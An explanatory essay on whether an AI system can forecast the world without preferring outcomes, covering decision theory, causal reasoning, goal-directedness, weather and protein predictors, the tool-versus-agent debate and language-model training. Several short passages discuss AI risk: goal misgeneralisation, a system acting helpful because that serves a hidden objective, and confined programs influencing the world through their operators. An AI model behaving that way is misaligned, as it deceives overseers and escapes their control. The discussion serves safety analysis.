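# Understanding and goals in AI: can a system predict the world without preferring any outcome?

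## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and preferring it?

Prediction and preference are two attitudes that a person, and perhaps a machine, can take towards the future. Predicting an event means giving it a probability, while preferring one event to another means ranking it higher, all else being equal. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has made a prediction without expressing a preference. A farmer who hopes for rain has a preference but may have no idea whether rain is coming. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, treats the two as separate inputs, with one set of numbers for how likely each outcome is and another for how good it is.

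People disagree about whether a capable mind could make predictions without having any preferences. The question matters for artificial intelligence because many of the dangers researchers fear from advanced AI involve systems that pursue their own goals, while much of the hoped-for benefit comes from systems that understand how the world works. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get the understanding without the goals at LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

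### Forecasts and "what if" questions

A predictor is a system that outputs a probability for some event, based on the information it is given. Weather models are predictors, and so are language models that give a probability to each possible next word. Understanding usually means more than prediction of this kind. Someone who understands a business can tell what it will earn next month if nothing changes, and what it would earn if the owner raised the price.

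In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. Someone who sees umbrellas in the street should think rain more likely, but handing out umbrellas on a dry day doesn't bring rain. Pearl writes the probability of rain after seeing umbrellas as P(rain | umbrellas) and the probability after handing them out as P(rain | do(umbrellas)), where "do" marks that somebody has set the variable rather than just observed it. A person who stayed dry under her umbrella is imagining when she wonders whether she would have got wet without it. To answer, she has to keep everything else she knows about that day the same and change only the umbrella.

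Pearl's own example of doing is a shop that considers doubling its price, a question that he says sales records alone cannot answer. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the shop gets the same number of visitors every day, that half of all days fall in a season when people are keener to buy, and that the shop charges its higher price mostly in that season. In season, 60% of visitors buy at the high price and 70% at the low price; out of season, 20% and 30%. If nine in ten high-price days fall in season and only one in ten low-price days do, the records show 56% of visitors buying at the high price and 34% at the low one, as though expense attracted customers. To isolate what the price does, Pearl weights each season by how common it is overall:

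P(sale | do(price)) = Σ P(sale | price, season) × P(season), summed over the seasons.

That gives 40% at the high price and 50% at the low one, so raising the price reduces sales after all. The correction assumes that season is the only thing that influences both price and sales, and these records can't confirm or refute that.

The calculation covers an action and its consequences, yet no step in it ranks the consequences. A rival who hoped to see the shop fail would arrive at the same 40% and 50%. (Pearl offered his three levels partly as a verdict on what the learning machines of 2018 could not do. The verdict belongs to its time; the sorting of questions does not depend on it.)

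A system that can answer all three kinds of question has what researchers call a world model, an internal representation it can use to work out what will happen, or what would happen if something changed. Researchers use the term loosely, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that results based on different meanings of it may not be comparable.

Accurate forecasts alone do not show that a system has a world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have generalized correctly from those examples.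 Instead, the forces it predicted fit nonsensical laws that differed between portions of the data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. The earlier network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate bins, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols, and it could draw on a long stretch of the orbit. Liu and colleagues supplied continuous coordinates, added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not accumulate, and limited the network's input to the last few positions. It then came to represent Newtonian forces. When given more past positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done. Planetary motion is a very narrow domain, and the result may not hold in broader ones, but in this case the network learned a mechanism, rather than just fitting curves, without anyone giving it a preference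 about where the planets went.

### Preference, utility and the umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude. To prefer A to B is to consider A more desirable or more worth choosing. Suppose a person can compare every pair of options on a finite list, and her preferences never run in a circle (tea over coffee, coffee over water, water over tea). Then we can give each option a number so that preferred options always get higher numbers. A rule that assigns such numbers is called a utility function. The numbers need not measure pleasure or self-interest. If someone would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner, her utility function gives the donation a higher number than the dinner.

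The expected-utility rule joins preference to prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets it out, the expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P<sub>A</sub>(o) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o,

where P<sub>A</sub>(o) is the probability of the outcome if the person does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The rule is to choose the action for which the sum is highest.

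Suppose two people accept the same forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella would certainly keep them dry, but it is a small nuisance, which counts as a loss of 1 for each of them. Getting wet is a loss of 5 for one and 2 for the other. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so the choice with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest expected loss.

| | Loss with umbrella | Expected loss without umbrella | Choice |
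|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | Takes it |
| Second person | 1 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | Leaves it |

Two people can agree about the chance of rain and act differently without either making a mistake. Given their preferences, one should carry an umbrella whenever the chance is above 20%, and the other only when it is above 50%. The forecast still affects what they do, since both would carry an umbrella at 80% and neither would at 10%. A third person who enjoyed getting wet would leave the umbrella at home even if rain were certain.

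The first two people also rank the outcomes in the same order: dry with free hands is best, dry with an umbrella is next, and wet is worst. They differ only in how much better they find each outcome than the next. Order alone therefore cannot settle a choice under uncertainty, and decision theorists need a way to measure these differences. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed inferring them from attitudes to gambles. If a person finds a 20% risk of a soaking exactly as bad as carrying an umbrella, a soaking must be five times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella. The 5 and the 2 do not show that the first person suffers more in the rain than the second, because each number is a multiple of that person's own dislike of umbrellas, and the two scales cannot be compared without further assumptions.

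In decision theory, an agent is a system that uses its beliefs and preferences to choose among possible actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that real agents only roughly maximize expected utility but still count as agents.

The definition of a preference is contested. Some economists identify preferences with patterns of choice, while most philosophers treat them as judgements that explain the choices. The economists' definition is easy to meet. For example, a weather model that always prints the most accurate figure it can compute might count as "preferring" to print it. That preference would be about what appears on the screen, not about whether it rains.

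### Four meanings of "goal"

Much of the argument over whether AI systems have goals comes from people using the word "goal" for different things. Engineers often mean the score used in training, such as how much probability a network gave to the word that actually came next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve that score, but the finished network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Bengio and colleagues discuss a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training and testing but different behaviour once people use it.

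A goal can also be a target that the system represents. A chess program contains a test for checkmate and uses that test when it searches for a good move. But a system can represent a target without pursuing it. A detective who reconstructs a burglar's plan knows what the burglar wants to achieve without wanting to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues make a similar claim about science, that one can model agents without being an agent.

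In another sense, a goal is an outcome that a system reliably brings about from many starting points and despite obstacles. Some writers on AI risk call this wanting "in the behaviourist sense", and some of them argue that long and difficult tasks require it. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of obstacle the system can overcome. A thermostat has a little of it, because it turns on the heating to keep a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window, but it does nothing to get itself plugged in again if someone unplugs it. A chess engine keeps working towards checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes, but it can't respond if the opponent tips the board over.

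Last, a goal can be a felt desire, such as thirst or longing. People can have such desires without affecting the outcome, as when someone wishes for the rain to stop. A machine could also steer events towards an outcome without feeling any desire for it, so whether any machine feels anything is a separate question.

In practice, a system can have a goal in one of these senses but not another, which makes goals hard to detect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for examining a system's internal states as well as its behaviour, because good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable. A system with some other objective might behave helpfully because helpfulness serves that objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that either method can give an objective measure, partly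 because it is hard to tell one goal from a more finely specified one. A robot that always ends up in the kitchen might be heading for the kitchen, the kettle, or the warmest spot in the house. On this view, saying that a system has a goal means only that a certain formal model fits it well.

That objection counts against the idea that every system has one true goal, but it is weaker against the behaviourist test. An experimenter can move the kettle and see where the robot goes. A model that predicts the result correctly deserves more trust than one that does not, even if several models still fit the robot's behaviour.

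### Lacking goals and lacking the power to act

Bengio and colleagues, and later LawZero's researchers, break agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one state of the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred state. A goal-directed system selects its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about.

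Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness with two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. They count a classifier as having no preference if its training score depends only on how much probability it gave to the correct category, and as having one if its designers artificially give one category double weight. This is a preference only in a limited sense, because the second classifier favours one answer but does nothing to make that answer true. It therefore has a goal in the training sense but not in the behaviourist sense.

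The three-part scheme is most useful for distinguishing a system that has goals but cannot act on them from one that has no goals, since the two can look alike from outside. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, whom they describe as fully intelligent but with zero affordances. Such a person may still want many things. In fact, many patients can move their eyes, and once they have a way to spell out words with those movements, they can act on wishes they already had. A predictor without goals may be just as inactive, but giving it a keyboard, a bank account or a factory would not lead it to pursue any outcome, because it prefers none.

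Restricting a system's affordances and removing its goals also fail in different ways as safeguards. Restricting affordances works only while the restrictions hold, and Bengio and colleagues note that even a program confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it. A system without goals does not try to get around its restrictions, but someone else can supply a goal, for instance by repeatedly asking it what a person with a certain aim would do next and carrying out each answer. Its forecasts can also be wrong, and someone who acts on a mistaken forecast can cause harm that no one wanted. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore claim only that removing one of these components substantially reduces the risk, and their design restricts both affordances and goals.

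### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case of prediction in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at a single instant, and could analyse it all. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the past and the future equally well. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a feeble idea of it. In 1456 a comet had spread terror through Europe. Edmond Halley later recognised that it returned regularly and predicted its next return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut calculated how long Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and by the time it came back, scholars were looking forward to it.

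Laplace remarks that people used to pray for protection from comets and eclipses, but that nobody prayed for the sun and planets to stop, since observation had soon shown such prayers to be futile. People who discover that a prayer is futile lose a way they thought they had of influencing the outcome, but their preference may remain. A farmer who has given up praying about the weather, for example, may care about his crop as much as ever.

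Laplace describes everything his intelligence would know, but not whether it would prefer one outcome to another. In expected-utility terms, he specified every probability, each of them 0 or 1, but no utilities. Because the intelligence knows the laws as well as the facts, it could also work out what would have followed from a different starting point, and so answer Pearl's "what if" questions. Adding a ranking of all those possible worlds, reversing it or leaving it out would not change any forecast about the comet, so the knowledge does not logically contain a preference. Laplace stipulated this knowledge, however, so his example leaves open whether a system could learn so much without wanting something along the way.

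## How did machines come to predict while people did the choosing?

An animal has little use for a forecast it can't act on. Brains use a lot of energy (a human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest), and natural selection can favour a more accurate model of the world only if it changes how the animal behaves. Animals' models of the world therefore evolved together with hunger, fear and the other drives that lead animals to act on those models.

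An animal can still learn about its surroundings before it has a use for the knowledge. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding any food. When food appeared at the end of the maze on the eleventh day, these rats were soon making as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. They had learned the layout during the ten days without food. But they were hungry all along, and ready to use what they had learned as soon as it led to food.

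A machine can handle the prediction in a decision and leave the choice to its user. In the 1870s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine of gears and pulleys that added up the regular influences of the moon and sun and drew a curve of the tides at a port for months ahead. The curve did not depend on which tide the user wanted, so a captain who needed deep water and a cockle picker who needed bare sand could both use it.

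### Can a scientist just report the probability?

In the 1950s philosophers of science argued over whether human experts could divide the work in the same way. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of") that they could not. He wrote that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

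Ordinary statistical tests involve the same decision. A researcher who tests at the customary 5% level accepts that she will wrongly find an effect in about one out of twenty tests where none exists. Rudner quotes a textbook's concession that nothing is sacred about that figure. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

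Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting any. In his example, inspectors test a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor must decide whether to give the vaccine to children, and a vet whether to give it to pet monkeys. The hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus does not specify either use.

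Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inspectors' sample makes it 99% probable that the batch is safe, and that throwing away a safe batch counts as a loss of 1. If giving monkeys a bad batch counts as a loss of 19, the vet's expected loss is 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 if she uses the batch and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 if she discards it, so she should use it. If giving children a bad batch counts as a loss of 10,000, the doctor's expected loss from using it is 100, so he should discard it. To use the batch, the vet needs to be 95% sure that it is safe, and the doctor about 99.99% sure. If the inspectors announced only that they had accepted or rejected the batch, they would give either the vet or the doctor bad advice. Jeffrey adds that applying the strictest standard to everybody would not help, because it would be wrong for every user with less at stake.

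Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 99% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so still makes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. He counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his account does not resemble ordinary science, where a textbook on electrodynamics lists Maxwell's equations as laws without stating how probable they are.

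Jeffrey has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A person can be 99% confident of something without also declaring it true that 99% is the right figure, and she can change the figure if she comes to doubt it. But people make some value judgments before they arrive at a probability. An inspector who stops after testing a hundred vials has decided that a more precise answer isn't worth testing more. Such choices affect how good the probability is. They don't have to bias it towards the answer someone hopes for, but they can if the inspector picks his samples with that answer in mind.

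Other value judgments come later, when somebody has to put a probability into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate results. An adviser who can report only "likely" or "very likely", for example, must decide which way to round, and may reasonably round towards the less dangerous mistake. Jeffrey also has recent defenders. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, supports Jeffrey's reply with theories of rational belief. A computer that can give every user the full set of probabilities comes closer to Jeffrey's ideal than most human advisers can, at least until someone turns its output into a recommendation.

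### Medicine, weather and proteins

MYCIN, an expert system built by Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford in the 1970s, made recommendations about serious bacterial infections. An expert system is a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists. A doctor typed answers to MYCIN's questions about the patient and the laboratory results. MYCIN used several hundred rules to work backwards from each possible conclusion to the evidence that would support it. Under one rule, there was evidence of strength 0.7 for a group of bacteria called *Bacteroides* if the patient had a bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut.

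The designers called these strengths certainty factors. If another rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN combined the two as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. The result looked like a probability, but nothing guaranteed that 82% of such patients would have the organism, so MYCIN was a predictor only in a loose sense.

MYCIN then chose drugs, looking for a small combination that would cover the likely organisms and that the patient could tolerate. This raised Rudner's problem again, and MYCIN's designers had built into the program an answer to how likely an organism must be before it is worth treating. The doctor received a list of suspected organisms, a suggested prescription and, on request, the rules behind it, but still decided what to prescribe. In a 1979 evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, outside specialists compared treatments for ten cases of meningitis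 without knowing who had proposed them, and rated MYCIN's choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own experts. Even so, hospitals never adopted it for routine care.

Weather forecasting separates prediction from choice more cleanly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states, has long produced its forecasts by solving physical equations on a supercomputer. In 2025 it began running a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside this physics-based system. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that makes a single forecast at a time, in operation since 25 February 2025. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025).

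Each forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which the physics-based system builds from observations. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours later, uses that prediction as the new starting point, and repeats until the end of the forecast. Random noise inside the network makes the 51 runs differ. If 17 of them predict more than 50 millimetres of rain in a valley, a forecaster can put the probability of that much rain at about one third.

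The score used in training affects what kind of forecast a network produces. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that developers trained the first generation of these networks to minimise squared error, which made their maps too smooth. When a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the single map with the lowest expected squared error shows weak rain over both areas, even though the storm will hit only one of them. ECMWF used a different score for AIFS ENS. The network makes two forecasts, and the score penalises their average distance from what happened but gives some credit for the distance between them. If the temperature turned out to be 20 degrees, forecasts of 18 and 22 would score better than two forecasts of 18, although the average error is 2 degrees in both cases. Exaggerating the spread worsens the score over many forecasts, because the added error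 outweighs the added credit.

This score depends only on how well the forecast matches the actual weather. A correct forecast of drought scores as high as a correct forecast of rain, even if a farmer would prefer rain. The designers choose which variables to grade and how much weight each gets, which makes the network better at some forecasts than others, but that choice does not rank one kind of weather above another.

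Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS improves on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for conditions above the surface, but it is worse at predicting wind speeds near the ground. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both systems gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, the neural network by more.

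ECMWF released the second version of both networks on 12 May 2026, adding forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the upgrade was needed partly because ECMWF had also changed the physics-based system that supplies the starting conditions. With the new starting conditions, the first version's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, until the developers trained the network further on data from the changed system. A predictor can therefore get worse for reasons unrelated to goals, because its inputs no longer resemble the data it learned from.

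ECMWF supplies forecasts to many people who want different things from them. Florian Pappenberger, then its director of forecasts, said when AIFS ENS came into service that users "decide what best suits their needs". ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) mentions farmers, energy suppliers and water managers as likely users of an experimental version that forecasts six weeks ahead. National weather services turn the forecasts into public warnings, and they face the same problem as the inspectors. A service that issues a warning whenever the chance of a flood reaches 10% will raise many false alarms, while one that waits for 60% will leave some towns without notice. Improving the forecast cannot settle which mistake is worse.

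The hurricane specialists at the US National Hurricane Center also use AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), DeepMind found that its model makes a three-day forecast about as good as a two-day forecast used to be. Dan Brown, who runs operations at the centre, told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that the specialists use their experience to decide which to trust and how to blend them.

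These specialists mostly make further predictions, checking the models against data from aircraft and satellites to work out where the storm will go and how strong it will be. State and local officials decide separately whether to order people to leave their homes. A better program might one day take over the blending without deciding whether an evacuation is justified.

AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, often when no decision depends on the result. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and what a protein does depends heavily on how its chain folds. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. John Jumper and colleagues described the second version of AlphaFold in 2021. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and the program looks up related proteins in other species. Positions that have tended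 to change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein, so comparing the sequences gives clues to its shape.

The network uses this to compute a position for each atom. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted position would agree with an experiment. A score below 50 often marks a stretch of the chain that has no fixed shape. A second set of scores estimates how reliably the network has placed different parts of the protein relative to each other. A biologist can use both sets of scores to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on.

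DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million predicted protein structures. None includes a judgment about whether the protein is worth studying or whether a drug should block it. An antibiotic developer may want to disable an enzyme that a detergent maker wants to improve, and both can start from the same file.

### What prediction is worth without judgment

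University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb turned this division of labour into a general account of AI in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When coffee gets cheaper, people drink more of it and also want more sugar. They argue that cheaper prediction likewise raises the value of what people need to use it, above all judgment. They use "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each action's result would be in each situation.

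A bank's fraud model, for example, may give a 5% chance that a credit card payment is fraudulent, but whether to block the payment also depends on what a fraud would cost and how much goodwill the bank would lose by declining an honest customer's card in a restaurant. The model cannot estimate that loss of goodwill, so someone at the bank has to.

The standard theory of choice leaves out the effort this thinking takes. In a more technical paper, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the three economists model a decision-maker who must put effort into working out the payoffs for each situation that might arise. In their model, prediction and judgment raise each other's value as long as judgment isn't too difficult. When there are very many possible situations, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it allows decisions to be automated.

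At the bank, no employee considers each payment as it comes in. Someone decided what a fraud and an insulted customer would cost, a programmer wrote the figures into the system, and the computer now blocks payments in a fraction of a second. People still supplied the judgment, but they did so months earlier and for millions of cases at once. A program may also learn to imitate that judgment if it has enough records of people's past choices. The economists' division of labour is therefore compatible with a machine that acts alone.

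### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could keep people in charge of the action. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligent machines and, in his view, simply assumed that such machines would have goals. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces this part of his critique. (He had already discussed the idea with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn in 2011.)

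Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow that route, ask for another or ignore it. He said a tool and an agent differ in one step of the program. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data. A tool then explains the result to a person, along with the alternatives and their likely consequences, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can choose which kind to write wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it.

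Karnofsky distinguished tools of this kind from oracles, AI systems whose only actions are answers to questions. The writers he was criticising pictured an oracle as a machine with its own aims, locked in a box. A tool would have nothing to gain by deceiving its user. If it lacked data, it could explain what data would help, but would leave collecting them to its user. He thought a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how a general AI would work, since almost all software could run as a tool and most of it did.

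Google Maps is a slightly awkward example, however, because the calculation needs a P to begin with. When a route planner looks for the fastest route, its designers have already decided that time is what counts. If the fastest way to the airport takes 22 minutes past a primary school and the ring road takes 24, the planner puts the school route first. A driver who studies the map can overrule it, but one who just follows the spoken directions has in effect adopted the designers' choice. The planner has a represented target, as a chess program does, but it isn't goal-directed in the worrying sense, because it does nothing to clear the traffic or keep the driver from taking another road.

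Karnofsky also guessed, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence inherently works in separate steps, listing possible actions and scoring each before acting. His proposal relies on that guess, because a program must make a table of scored options before it can show one to its user.

### From text predictor to agent

The general-purpose AI systems that followed began as predictors of text. Developers train a language model to predict a large part of the internet's text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. To write something new, an ordinary program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

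A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues documents, which is not always what a user wants. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common online. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape a base model's behaviour.

Instruction training usually comes next. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-3, a base model, and had contractors write good responses to thousands of requests. They then trained the model on these responses, token by token. At this stage it was still learning to predict text, but now the text was what a helpful assistant would write.

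Reinforcement learning changed what the training rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and estimates the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

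If A's number is higher by 2, for instance, the chance is about 88%. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the instruction-trained model. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

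The reward model predicts human preferences. The language model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities now reflect which answers earned high scores instead of estimating what a human author would have written. The contractors supplied what the economists call judgment during training, so the finished model can apply an imitation of that judgment to requests the contractors never saw.

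From 2024, developers made much more use of rewards for results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of models trained this way. A model may write thousands of tokens of working before it reaches an answer, and a reward at the end makes the whole sequence more likely in future. This training selects outputs by what they lead to, which makes it more plausible that the finished model does the same. People disagree about whether it does, and about whether predicting text alone could produce goals.

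The model still only outputs text. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code wrapped around the model, gives it ways to act. *ReAct* (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, describes an early version. For example, when a user asks a coding agent to repair a program, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available commands. The model might output a command to open a file. The scaffold opens it, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. The model may then output a correction. The scaffold makes the change, runs the program's tests and passes any error message back to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that the work is finished or the loop reaches a limit set by the developer or user. Developers can also use reinforcement learning on whole runs of this loop, rewarding the model when the repaired program works.

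### Karnofsky's default in 2026

By 2026, agents of this kind are everyday commercial products. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, read and edit a customer's files, run programs and correct their own mistakes over many steps. Many people still use the same companies' models as Karnofsky imagined, by asking a question and deciding for themselves what to do with the answer. His default also still fits specialised predictors such as AIFS and AlphaFold. But his claim was about general AI, and the companies that build the most general systems have worked hard to turn them into agents.

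Part of the reason is demand. In 2012, commenters on the forum post pointed out that people already ran agents, such as scripts that monitor servers and robots that clean living rooms, and would want more of them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will also outperform tools. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, and replied that anyone who did so would be deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. He gave less attention to convenience. For example, a programmer who has to copy fifty suggested changes into fifty files will soon want the computer to do it.

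The way language models work also undermined his guess about separate steps. A coding agent usually outputs its next command without first producing a table of possible commands and their scores, so the user has none to inspect. If the user asks for reasons, the model generates more text, which may not match how the network arrived at the command.

Programmers can still separate choosing an action from carrying it out, because the scaffold handles the second step. Claude Code, for example, normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command that could do damage, though users can relax or switch off many of these checks. Karnofsky was right that the difference between a tool and an agent could come down to one replaceable step. But a person who approves commands one at a time has much less information than a driver looking at three routes on a map, and after many approvals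 she may not be reading the commands closely.

Tools and agents now also work together. ECMWF is developing "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts that help AI agents find and use its forecasts. For ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026), researchers first asked an agent to plot a week of temperatures over Italy with no guidance, repeating the task ten times across seven datasets from six providers. They recorded 27 obstacles, 19 of which involved software tools and documentation. The forecasting network is unchanged and still predicts the weather without preferring any outcome, while the agent decides which data to fetch and how to present them. *From question to forecast* says that agents need, among other things, to distinguish raw model output from an official warning. An agent that confused the two might report a 20% chance of flooding as though a meteorologist had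 already judged it high enough to act on.

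## Could a mind foresee everything and have no reason to prefer any of it?

Laplace described an intelligence that would know the whole future, but he did not say whether it would want any of it. He could leave that out only if knowledge does not by itself produce desires. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had defended that view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

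Hume thought that we use reason either to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or to learn causes and effects from experience. A merchant who wants to pay his debts adds up his accounts to learn how much he owes, but the sum doesn't give him the wish to pay. Similarly, Hume argued that learning that one thing causes another will not move us if we care about neither.

Hume added that a desire does not describe anything, so it can't be true or false, and there is nothing in the desire itself for reasoning to correct. In his view, a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake, as when someone wants to drink from a bottle because he wrongly thinks it contains wine, or when he chooses a means that won't work. Hume accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He meant only that this preference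 involves no error of reasoning, not that anyone should have it.

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu divides the modern version of this view into two claims. The first is that people act only when they have a desire, and that a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it is enough to make them act. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. If the second claim is true, a mind that began with only forecasts could never reason its way to a first desire. It could still acquire one without reasoning, as people do when they get hungry.

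The obvious objection is that people sometimes do what they think is right against everything they want. The American philosopher David Lewis, who sided with Hume, opens *Desire as Belief* (1988) with an example in which a university department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy, and you reluctantly vote for him. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, because you look forward to it with pleasure. Your desire to hire the best candidate is still a desire, even though it comes without that feeling.

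This reply protects Hume's view only by making it true by definition, since whatever moves a person then counts as a desire. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use "desire" in this technical sense. The wide sense is the useful one here because a mind without preferences would have to lack cold desires as well as warm ones. A cold desire to hire the best candidate ranks one outcome above another, just as a warm desire does.

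### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up containing the same words. But suppose the man's list says butter and he buys margarine. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing the word on his list. If the detective's list says butter, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should change the word to "margarine".

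Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". As Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain, when a belief and the world disagree, the belief ought to change, and when a desire and the world disagree, the world should change. (Some theories of the brain try to manage with beliefs alone by treating desires as a kind of prediction.)

A weather forecast is like the detective's list. If the forecast is for rain and the day stays dry, the forecasters adjust their model. But the content of a list does not show which kind it is. The number 20 stored in a heating controller may be the room's current temperature or the temperature the controller is supposed to reach. An engineer has to look at what the rest of the machine does with the number to find out which.

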